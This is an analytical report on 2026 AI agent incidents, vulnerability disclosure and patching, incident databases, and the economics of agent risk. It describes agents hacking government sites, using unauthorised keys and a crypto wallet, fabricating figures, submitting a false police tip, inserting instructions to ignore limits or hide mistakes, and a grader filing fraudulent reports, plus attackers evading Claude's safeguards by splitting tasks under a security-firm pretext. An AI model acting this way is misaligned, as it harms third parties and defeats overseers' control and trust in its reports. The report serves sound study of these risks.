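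In the most aggressive of the American cases, agents apparently belonging to OpenAI attempted a crude hack of the Department of Education's civil rights office (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, discovered the attempt. It also found activity on websites of the Justice and Commerce departments and of five states, but could not clearly attribute some of this activity to OpenAI.

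The Transluce findings matter because they come from an outside group, whereas most of what is known about such cases comes from the developers. They also show that an agent can try to hack even when its task doesn't involve hacking. But all the American activity that OpenAI has acknowledged took place before release, so it is weak evidence about agents with production safeguards.

Six cases that OpenAI published on September 16 follow a similar pattern. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model asked to find earnings figures for a county in California. It used an exposed key without authorisation, still couldn't get the figures, and made them up. No system was damaged, but a reader would have received false figures that seemed to come from the requested source, which is a real harm. Another model correctly answered a question about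 lakes, then uploaded its own file to the internet so it would have a web page to cite.

Two of the six cases concern the summaries that replace the record of a long session. An unreleased model added unrelated instructions to 27 summaries, including instructions to disregard its normal limits. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model added instructions to hide mistakes from the user. If a released model did this, it could stop following an instruction to stay within bounds partway through a long job. OpenAI observed the instructions to hide mistakes in training, so they do not show that customers' agents do the same.

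Agents may also have mishandled customers' data. Daily Pakistan's *US Govt Websites targeted by OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents* reports that OpenAI disclosed at least 53 cases in which an agent moved an image from a ChatGPT user's activity somewhere it should not have gone. The users had allowed OpenAI to train on their data. This account is second-hand and calls for some caution, but it suggests that agents can harm customers before any customer uses them.

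### What OpenAI disclosed in October

OpenAI added four more cases, all from June, to its disclosure page in mid-October, bringing the total to 19. It had not known about three of the four until August or September, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI marked two of the four as critical. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. The model's output included several questions about whether its actions were ethical, but it went ahead. The automated grader accepted some of its answers and rejected others, so it did not consistently penalise the behaviour. OpenAI has not named the website. In the other critical case, a model that was looking up public data gained access to internal systems and changed them.

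In a third case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was working on a task during testing when it made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have taken it. OpenAI describes the wallet as a funded test wallet, so the owner probably lost little. The reasoning is more worrying than the payment, because an agent that treats poorly protected property as free to take could justify using a customer's forgotten credentials in the same way.

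OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation. But in the most recent case on its page, from October 6, a model that OpenAI uses as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. OpenAI also uses models to review other models in its products, so the reviewing models' honesty matters to customers too.

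### A false police tip from Claude

Anthropic published its own set of cases on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It considers them much less severe than its earlier hacking incidents and says they had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, but the Philadelphia police identified themselves.

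On July 18 a Claude model visited a website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and submitted a tip claiming it might have seen someone matching a description. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 and adds that it left the name and contact fields empty. The model's instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

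The gap in the instructions helps explain the false statement to the police but is a weak excuse for it, since nobody had authorised one. The harm was small because the police website flagged the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators, not because of any safeguard of Anthropic's. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. They also said that Anthropic attributed the tip to an automated testing process and stopped that process after discovering the incident.

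The instruction was clearer in another case Cross reports, in which a Claude agent submitted a federal government form after being explicitly told not to. In a third, an agent exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying the usual fee. The data was public, so the direct loss was at most the fee, but a person who did this deliberately would know they were taking something they were supposed to pay for.

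The title of Anthropic's report refers to both evaluations and internal use, but Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, reports that the government cases occurred during testing. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access in the testing phase of training. The Trump administration announced on the same day that AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents.

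### Where the cases arose

The table includes only cases outside hacking tests. If a developer has not said which production safeguards were on, the entry lists the other limits known to have applied.

| Case | Setting | Safeguards or limits | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub submission, disclosed July 2026 | Internal evaluation | Sandbox, and an instruction to post only to Slack | OpenAI's idea became public early |
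| Mathematical proof, May 2026 | Internal use | Monitoring, and a researcher who refused permission | Exposed credential, later disabled |
| Medicare statistics, June 2026 | Unclear | The website's access restrictions | Access to restricted spending data; no sign of access to patient records |
| US federal websites, disclosed September 2026 | Training and evaluation | The websites' own controls | No break-in found |
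| Hospital bed data, June 2026 | Training or evaluation | The website's block, and an inconsistent grader | Unauthorised download of 24 years of data |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, June 2026 | Testing | Not stated | An unauthorised payment |
| Police tip, July 2026 | Testing | Instructions against accounts and destructive submissions | A false tip, which the police website flagged as spam |
| Federal form, disclosed October 2026 | Apparently testing | An explicit instruction not to submit | Minimal, according to Anthropic |
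| State website, disclosed October 2026 | Apparently testing | The website's fee | An unpaid fee |

None of these cases is known to have come from a customer's session, so the developers are right that most of the serious cases arose before release. But agents also exceeded their authority on ordinary tasks, so hacking tests are not the only cause.

Accidents at companies such as PocketOS and Amazon provide most of the evidence from customers' own sessions. They show that agents can do serious damage in everyday use, though loose access controls contributed in both cases. The Trajectory Labs experiment suggests that safeguards don't always prevent more aggressive behaviour. Google's safeguards were reportedly on, but the prompt told the agents never to stop. Together, these cases make it likely that production safeguards reduce overreach but don't eliminate it.

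Developers can more easily find overreach in their own tests, where they hold the full records, than on customers' machines. Even in its own runs, OpenAI took months to discover some of the June cases. The lack of disclosed cases from customers' sessions is therefore only weak evidence that overreach is rare there.

### How often agents overstep in ordinary use

OpenAI's disclosures leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so no one can calculate an incident rate from them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that the disclosures don't reflect "how often misalignment occurs".

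The same limitation applies to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR had an AI agent search public documents and found 24 incidents with enough detail to include, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most happened in real use, which is good evidence that overreach also happens outside tests. But real use includes use by a developer's own staff, and 13 of the 24 incidents involve Mythos Preview, which was never available to the general public.

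Some of the percentages that companies publish don't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use. Anthropic's reviewing model missed 17% of overeager actions, which shows how well the reviewer works, not how often Claude oversteps. Six of 141,006 runs reached real organisations, or about one in 23,500, but that rate covers only hacking tests and the most serious kind of outcome.

Developers' monitoring of their own staff's coding agents is a better source for ordinary work. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that reviews tens of millions of interactions with OpenAI's internal agents and flags actions that depart from what the user wanted. A record of that size can show reliably how often such actions occur, provided that people check a sample of the sessions the monitor passed as well as those it flagged. Otherwise the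 rate would exclude any cases the monitor missed.

In a survey by the security company Salt Security, which Cross reports, 49.8% of security and technology professionals at organisations that use agents confirmed or suspected that an agent had taken an unauthorised action in the past year. An organisation may run thousands of sessions and need only one incident to answer yes, so this figure is not a rate per session. Including suspected incidents also makes it larger. On the other hand, only 12.5% of the organisations could consistently trace everything an agent did, so some who answered no may have missed incidents.

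It is also unclear whether newer models do better. METR's list includes one incident from Claude Opus 4.6, seven from Opus 4.7 and 13 from Mythos Preview, three models released within a few months of one another. The count may have risen because newer models overstep more often, or because Anthropic looked harder or described more of what it found. OpenAI's long-running model was at first worse than its predecessors, then improved with further training. A fair comparison would give old and new models the same ordinary coding tasks, safeguards and amount of time.

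Older and less capable models can overstep too. Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the police, is a small, inexpensive model that Anthropic released in 2025.

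## Are flaws fixed faster than attackers can use them?

Some overreach might be worth tolerating if agents' security work made software much safer. Agents have found tens of thousands of flaws, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone confirms it is real, the maintainers write and release a fix, and every user installs it.

Releasing a fix also helps attackers. Anyone can compare the new version of an open-source program with the old one, and the changed lines show where the flaw was. Agents increase this danger because they are good at turning a known flaw into a working attack, the skill that ExploitGym tests. Anthropic follows the industry custom of withholding details of a flaw for about 45 days after the fix is released, so that users have time to update, but the fix is already public during that time.

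### One flaw in Ghost

Ghost is a program for running blogs and newsletters. Over 100,000 websites actively use it, according to SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites*. In February 2026, Claude found a critical flaw in Ghost that let a stranger read a site's database, including a key that gives control over everything the site publishes.

The timeline in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost* shows that the first stages of fixing a flaw can be quick. Anthropic logged and reported the flaw on February 15, Ghost's maintainers replied the same day, and they released a fix on February 16. The flaw became public on February 19.

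On May 7, 80 days after the fix, the Chinese security laboratory QiAnXin XLab noticed that attackers were using the flaw. XLab's *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers stole sites' keys and added malicious code to articles. Visitors then saw a fake "verify you are human" page that tricked them into installing malware. XLab counted 156 affected sites by May 10 and more than 700 by May 17, including sites at Harvard and Oxford. It wrote to the owners, but the vast majority never answered.

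One owner removed the malicious code, and within a week a second group had added its own. Updating Ghost doesn't cancel stolen keys, so XLab advises owners to also replace all their keys and passwords.

SecurityWeek reports that the attackers compiled one of their files on February 16, the day of the repair. That file installs malware on visitors' computers and plays no part in breaking into Ghost, so its date is only weak evidence that the attackers studied the repair immediately.

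It is hard to know whether the discovery left Ghost's users better off. If Claude had missed the flaw, these 700 sites might have escaped. But an attacker might have found it first, and then none of the 100,000 sites would have had a fix to install.

### How many flaws get repaired

Ghost's one-day repair was unusually fast. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

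| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known repair | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Flaws without a known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a repair doubled, but the number waiting for one tripled. In May, Anthropic attributed the low share partly to most reports still being within the 90 days that maintainers usually get. That explanation no longer applies to the older reports, whose 90 days have passed. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by May 22, 61% of those flaws would still have been without a repair more than five months later.

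The true share is probably somewhat higher. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says many reported findings were duplicates, which the company no longer counts. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may describe flaws that don't exist.

By May, maintainers had repaired a slightly higher share of the serious flaws, 75 of the 530 that Anthropic rated high or critical (14%). Anthropic puts the average time to repair a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only completed repairs, it leaves out the flaws that were taking longest.

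In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a fix, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding and reveals the details later, so outsiders can check that it hasn't altered the finding. They still can't judge the thousands of findings that remain secret.

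Some of the delay in fixing flaws occurs before maintainers hear of them. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 of these. Some of the others were already known, and Anthropic says it and its partners lack the capacity to report the rest faster.

Companies fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects do. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool for scanning one's own software, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers, who must also coordinate with whoever reported the flaw.

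### What maintainers say about the reports

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, changed his mind about agent-written reports in the spring of 2026. He had long complained about "AI slop", or worthless AI-generated reports, and curl stopped paying rewards for reports on February 1 because of it. By April, he was writing in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) that curl was getting more reports than before and that they were much better.

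Even when reports are "high quality", most don't identify a vulnerability. curl confirms about 15 to 16% of them, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of the same post. In one week that month, the project received seven reports and confirmed one. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* explains that many of the others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

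Better reports can take more work to review, because a maintainer can't dismiss a long and plausible one at a glance. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours. Maintainers of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Django, described the same trend in a poll he ran, though those receiving many reports were probably more likely to answer. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

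In July, curl accepted no vulnerability reports. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and other posts, Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers could rest and work on features again. He didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited, but thought it unlikely.

In May, Stenberg took comfort that nobody was finding terrible flaws in curl. In October, he announced a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the first high-severity one since 2023. The project released it a few weeks early because of that flaw. He doesn't say whether an agent found it, but it suggests that maintainers can't safely ignore the flood of reports for long.

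### How soon attacks follow

Attackers often exploit flaws before a patch exists. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, estimates that exploitation in 2025 began an average of seven days before the patch was released. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier averages as one day before the patch in 2024 and 63 days after it in 2018.

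These averages cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers use. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before, and put the rate at 0.8% of disclosures. So most of the unrepaired flaws on Anthropic's list will probably never be attacked, unless agents make it easy to attack many more of them.

When attackers do use a flaw, organisations are usually too slow to fix it. Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of known exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5. In a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, only 26% of the flaws on that list were fully repaired in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop. The 5-day and 43-day medians come from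 different samples, and the actual gap could be wider because the government may list a flaw some time after the first attack.

Agents did not cause this slow patching. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predates the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws. But that surge gives the same organisations more patches to install.

A Linux flaw called Copy Fail shows how little time users may have to install a repair before attackers can use a flaw. Researchers at the security company Theori found it partly with an AI tool and reported it on March 23, 2026. Linux developers repaired it on April 1, and Theori made it public on April 29 together with a working exploit. Within days the US government had added it to its list of flaws under attack. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* reports that some major versions of Linux had not yet shipped the repair, whereas CyberScoop says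 the affected major versions had shipped it before the announcement. Even if CyberScoop is right, users still had to install the repair.

How much agents improve security depends largely on whether attacks come before or after a fix is available. An agent helps defenders when it finds a flaw they have missed and attackers already know about. Finding more flaws doesn't help when a fix exists but nobody installs it, as on the Ghost sites.

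### What attackers have done with agents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on companies and government agencies. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. People chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude and approved the main steps. Claude did the rest, including scanning networks, writing exploits and sorting stolen data. It sometimes reported having credentials that did not work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but published few technical details that others could use to check this.

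Mandiant's 2025 investigations found agents playing a smaller role. One credential-stealing program looked for AI command-line tools on the infected computer and gave them prewritten prompts to search for configuration files. The AI tool only ran a search that people had planned. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures. That judgement applies to the models of 2025, which came before Mythos Preview and its successors.

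The 2026 attacks on Ghost were highly automated, from scanning for vulnerable sites to altering their articles. XLab doesn't attribute this to AI agents, and ordinary scripts could do it.

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July is the clearest case of agents acting alone. Nobody asked them to attack the company, and they chose the target and methods themselves. This is good evidence that agents have the skill to carry out a long intrusion without direction. It is weaker evidence of how many criminals can get agents to do this, because OpenAI had supplied the models, computing power and an environment without filters.

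### When safeguards block the defenders

Commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face investigate that intrusion because the work meant sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face hasn't named the models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, while Fortune (2026) mentions only one unnamed model from a leading US company.

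Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in that data, inside Hugging Face's systems.

Before it knew who the attacker was, Hugging Face complained that usage policies restricted its own investigators but not the attacker. The attacking agents turned out to be OpenAI's, and OpenAI had switched off their filters. The case is therefore strong evidence that filters can obstruct defenders, but it doesn't show how well filters work against an attacker who has to get past them.

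The espionage campaign is better evidence on that point. The spies used Claude, a commercial model, with its safeguards on. They got around the safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking pieces and telling Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Attackers have time to prepare a disguise like this, but a company under attack has raw logs and needs an answer quickly, so the same safeguards can hinder honest users more than attackers.

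But commercial models have safeguards besides filters. Anthropic noticed the spies' activity, closed their accounts and warned the organisations affected. Nobody could have done that if the spies had run GLM-5.2 on their own machines, and criminals can download it as easily as Hugging Face did. Filters on commercial models therefore help most when those models are much better at hacking than the ones anyone can download. As that gap closes, attackers lose less by switching to downloadable models, while defenders who rely on commercial models still face refusals.

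The delay did little harm to Hugging Face because the company had the staff and hardware to run a large model and finished the analysis in hours. A small company like PocketOS would struggle to do the same. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to prepare for such refusals when they choose their tools.

### What decides who benefits

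Early access to strong models favours defenders, because they can fix flaws before attackers have an equally good way to find them. The advantage is temporary, since Anthropic expects many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. Defenders will gain little from it if repairs are still backlogged by then.

Automatic updates matter at least as much. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users get Mozilla's fixes without doing anything. Site owners who ran Ghost themselves had to notice the new version and install it, and hundreds still hadn't after nearly three months. Routers and other network equipment are even harder to protect, because they often can't run the usual security software and an intruder may stay in them unnoticed for more than a year.

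Funding maintainers would shorten the repair backlog, but the companies that depend on their work don't always pay. Stenberg had promised to keep helping paying customers during curl's month without reports, which gave worried companies a reason to buy a support contract, but none did. Anthropic has formed a partnership with the Alpha-Omega project, which helps maintainers process security reports.

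Attackers can exploit old copies of software even after its maintainers have fixed the flaws. In 2026 a large US power company asked curl to update an outdated copy of its code on a Windows computer, because a security scanner had found known flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had to refuse. Thousands of Windows programs use curl's code, and many install their own copy, which only the program's maker can safely replace. The power company did not know which program had installed this one.

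## How large are the losses, and who bears them?

The power company could not remove a flaw that another firm's program had brought onto its computer. Accidents caused by agents also often hurt people and businesses that had no say in using the agent, such as the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS. Whether agents are worth using depends on how often such losses happen, how large they are and who bears them. Companies have published many incident counts but very few figures for what the incidents cost.

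### What the security companies count

Manifold Security keeps a ledger of public incidents in which an agent did something harmful that its operator had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger listed 59 incidents as of October 30, 2026. The median time from the agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. The true delay is probably longer, because the ledger can't include incidents that companies are still keeping secret. Companies fully explained the cause in only 24% of cases and gave the exact model and version in 12%.

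In Salt Security's survey, more than four in ten of the respondents who confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action said an agent had modified or deleted data, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. That is about a fifth of everyone surveyed, including some who only suspect it happened.

Manifold and Salt sell security products, so alarming numbers are good for their business. Other sellers' surveys have the same problem, and their results depend heavily on the question. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that agents had gone outside their intended scope at 65% of organisations. 29% of organisations suffered measurable harm, and 36% caught the problem before it did damage. Similar questions can also produce different answers. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey described in Zenity's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*,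 47% of respondents had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 65% in another of the Alliance's surveys.

One of the few dollar figures comes from a survey by the security company Akeyless. Organisations in the survey spent an average of more than $1 million in a year responding to problems with agents' identities and security, according to Business News This Week's *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026). That figure includes work such as replacing credentials that may have leaked, and a few very large organisations could raise the average a lot, so it does not show what a typical accident costs.

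### Independent databases

University researchers built a more careful list in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026). They used AI agents to collect 253 reports and check them against the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76 records, and in two more the sources contradicted the report. One of those two was a headline saying that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's own investigation blamed the deletion on human error.

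Of the 199 incidents included, 72 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, and 62 of those 72 involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm.

Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents. Hostile text or untrustworthy software caused 31 of these. Of the other 36, Wang and colleagues classify 21 as actions on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or folder, and only six as cases where the agent ignored an explicit rule. In developers' own tests, by contrast, 21 of 30 incidents involved an agent leaving its scope to reach its goal. These figures support the view that many accidents in ordinary coding are plain mistakes made worse by broad access. But AI models assigned the labels, based on the cause closest to the agent's final decision, so an agent that used someone else's key and then deleted the wrong database could be counted under wrong-target mistakes.

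The list almost certainly misses most accidents. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) draws on 547 confirmed failures of coding agents, all taken from bug reports on GitHub, and few of those would make the news.

Larger catalogues can also be misleading. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 records. More than half are vulnerabilities that researchers reported or attacks they demonstrated, and only five of those harmed anyone. The authors' employer sells agent security, so this catalogue isn't fully independent either, although it separates real harm from demonstrations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor based on news reports. One of its entries, *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), describes a security company's survey rather than a particular incident.

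### Why the counts don't give a failure rate

Wang and colleagues counted 63 incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026, but nobody has published how often people run coding agents, so the failure rate is unknown. The risk per run fell if people used agents four times as much in 2026, but more than doubled if they used them about as much as before. Some of the increase may also be due to journalists reporting a larger share of the accidents.

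Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts depend on who publishes. In their catalogue, 24% of the records in which a generative AI system itself took an action involved real harm. Excluding the ten largest sources raises that share to 40%.

Experiments don't show how often coding agents cause accidents in ordinary work. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline and gave five current models the same tasks. The models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, but every run contained the hazard that had caused the original accident. Such hazards are far less common in ordinary work, and nobody knows how common they are.

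The companies that run the models can count sessions as well as accidents, as Anthropic did for its hacking tests. The same counts for ordinary coding would be far more useful than a longer list of incidents.

### A simple way to weigh benefit against loss

Even without good data, one can work out how safe an agent would have to be. Let *b* be the benefit of giving a task to an agent, after paying for the agent and for checking its work. Let *p* be the chance that the task ends in damage, and *L* the cost of that damage. Using the agent is worthwhile on average when

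*b* > *p* × *L*.

As an invented example, suppose a company gives agents 10,000 tasks a month and gains $20 on each. Each task has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a $500,000 loss.

| | Calculation | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 10,000 × $20 | $200,000 |
| Expected number of accidents | 10,000 ÷ 50,000 | 0.2, or one every five months |
| Expected loss | 0.2 × $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Net gain | $200,000 − $100,000 | $100,000 |

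The company breaks even when *p* equals *b* divided by *L*, which here is $20 ÷ $500,000, or 1 in 25,000. If accidents are more common than that, the company loses money on average.

People also delete databases by mistake, as one of Railway's customers did shortly before the PocketOS case. Some accidents would therefore happen without an agent, so *p* should include only the extra risk from using one.

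It is hard for a company to tell whether its agent's accident rate is above or below the break-even rate. An agent with twice the break-even rate would still have about a 45% chance of getting through a month without an accident. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 in 25,000, the company would need about 75,000 tasks without an accident, or seven and a half months of work. The agent in the example is worth using, but it would probably have had an accident by then.

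### How large is the benefit?

The benefit per task is uncertain too. In a 2026 study by He and colleagues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) roughly doubled at one firm. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in the same year that coding activity had risen far more than software releases. Both findings can be true, because a programmer can propose many more changes without the company finishing many more products.

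This matters because it is much easier to count code than to measure its value. If our invented company had based its $20 figure on the amount of code written, and only half of that code ended up in software that anyone used, the true benefit would be $100,000 a month, which would only just cover the expected loss. Anthropic's figure for the benefit of auto mode has the same weakness because it counts proposed code changes.

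### Rare and very large losses

In the example, every accident causes the same loss, whereas real losses range from a deleted test file to a break-in at another company. The largest can matter most even when they are very unlikely. Suppose each task also has a one-in-a-million chance of a $50 million loss, perhaps because an agent publishes customers' private records. At 10,000 tasks a month, this would happen about once every eight years, but it adds $500,000 a month to the expected loss. The agent's expected losses then exceed its benefits, although the company would more likely than not go five years without a $50 million loss.

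A small company also can't rely on averages alone. In the original example, the chance of at least one accident in the first month is 18%. A company that can't afford to lose $500,000 might go out of business before it has collected much of the benefit.

### Many copies making the same mistake

Accidents are also more dangerous when they happen together. If 1,000 companies used the agent in the example, they would expect about 200 accidents a month in total. If a faulty update caused all 200 in one afternoon, the consequences would be much worse than if they were spread over the month. Railway could hardly rescue 200 customers at once as quickly as it rescued PocketOS.

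Copies of the same model tend to repeat one another's mistakes. Wang and colleagues reran 15 of their reconstructions 30 times each with one OpenAI model. The model caused harm again in every reconstruction where it had done so before, and still caused none in the others.

Switching to another company's model doesn't always help. In a reconstruction of the Medicare case, five models from four developers used a browser's saved login to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs. The choice of model matters more for some mistakes. In eight reconstructions of incidents where an agent had ignored an explicit rule, OpenAI's two models caused no harm, while the three models from other developers caused harm in 23% to 30% of runs.

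Because these mistakes recur, developers can test for them. Running the whole set of reconstructions on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model. When Wang and colleagues tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, it did not make five mistakes that at least four of the earlier models had made. They also found that a warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five earlier models, while a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left most of the harm in place. Developers can write such warnings only for hazards they already know about.

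### Losses that nobody can undo

Money can't replace everything an agent may delete, although the formula measures every loss in money. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Among cases whose reports made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40% ended in permanent loss, total or partial.

Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* similarly reports that four of the nine victims recovered nothing and two recovered only part of their data. In December 2025, a developer asked Claude Code to clean up an old project on a Mac. The agent ran a delete command that listed three folders and then "~/", the user's entire home folder. The command erased family photos and years of work. Recovery software found nothing because the drive had already cleared the space.

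People are probably more likely to write about a permanent loss than one they fixed in an hour, so both sources may overstate how common permanent losses are. Still, such losses are common enough to justify stricter rules for irreversible actions. Adversa AI, which sells a product for this purpose, suggests requiring approval only for irreversible commands, which it estimates are about 2% of the total. That would also avoid much of the fatigue that leads people to approve everything.

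### Costs that fall on outsiders

A company deciding whether to use an agent will count its own losses, so it will accept too much risk if other people bear most of the damage. Suppose the company in the example pays only $100,000 of each $500,000 loss, and its customers or strangers bear the rest. The company's break-even chance of an accident rises from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 5,000, so it would gain from using an agent up to five times as dangerous as is worthwhile when everyone's losses are counted.

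Outsiders have been harmed in many of the cases. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and hire specialists, and a volunteer on GitHub had to deal with a fake reviewer. Outsiders can also benefit, because when an agent finds a flaw in open-source software, everyone who installs the repair is safer, and the company that paid for the agent doesn't collect that benefit.

Slow disclosure adds to outsiders' losses, because people can't replace a stolen password until they know it was stolen. In the Cequence survey, a customer or partner gave the first sign of trouble at about 4% of the organisations. Outsiders may also not know whom to complain to. Cross reports that a fleet of agents made its own access tokens to get past a mapping service's defences against bots, apparently without anyone telling it to. No company has publicly claimed those agents.

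### Who pays at present

The PocketOS case shows how contracts distribute a loss. The rental firms were PocketOS's customers, so they would normally have to claim compensation from PocketOS, which could then try to recover the money from Cursor or Railway. But software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at about what the customer has paid over the past year. Such a cap would leave PocketOS with most of a large loss. Crane called in lawyers, but the published accounts don't mention compensation from either vendor.

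Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Help Net Security (*AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 2026) that regulators and courts consistently hold the organisation that switched on the agent responsible, and that "the vendor is never the answer". He adds that financial regulators in Britain and Australia expect a named person to be accountable for what a firm's AI does.

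This is a reasonable starting point, since a company usually can't escape its duties to customers by blaming its tools, but "never" is too strong. In July, OpenAI was both the vendor and the organisation that had switched on the agents. Cross describes liability for unintended actions as largely unsettled, which seems more accurate when an agent harms a stranger.

Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* sets out several grounds on which outsiders might make a claim. One is breach of a website's terms of use. GitHub reportedly confirmed that the agent in AISI's test had broken its terms, so it may have a contract claim. The volunteer whose project the agent targeted had no contract with AISI, but he might be able to complain of misrepresentation instead, since the agent used false identities to try to get its code approved.

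Mondaq cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws in connection with the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The federal act lets some victims sue, but its main provisions concern intentional access. OpenAI had told its agents to use only the specified vulnerability, so it would be hard to show that the company intended them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face might have a better chance with a negligence claim, which requires a failure to take reasonable care but no intention to do harm. The warnings that OpenAI's staff failed to act on in June would support such a claim. But courts in many places restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

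Anyone who sues also has to prove what the agent did, and the operator usually holds the records. A group of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, has proposed a scheme that would require members to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The scheme would make claims easier to prove if victims could see those records, but it would bind only the companies that join.
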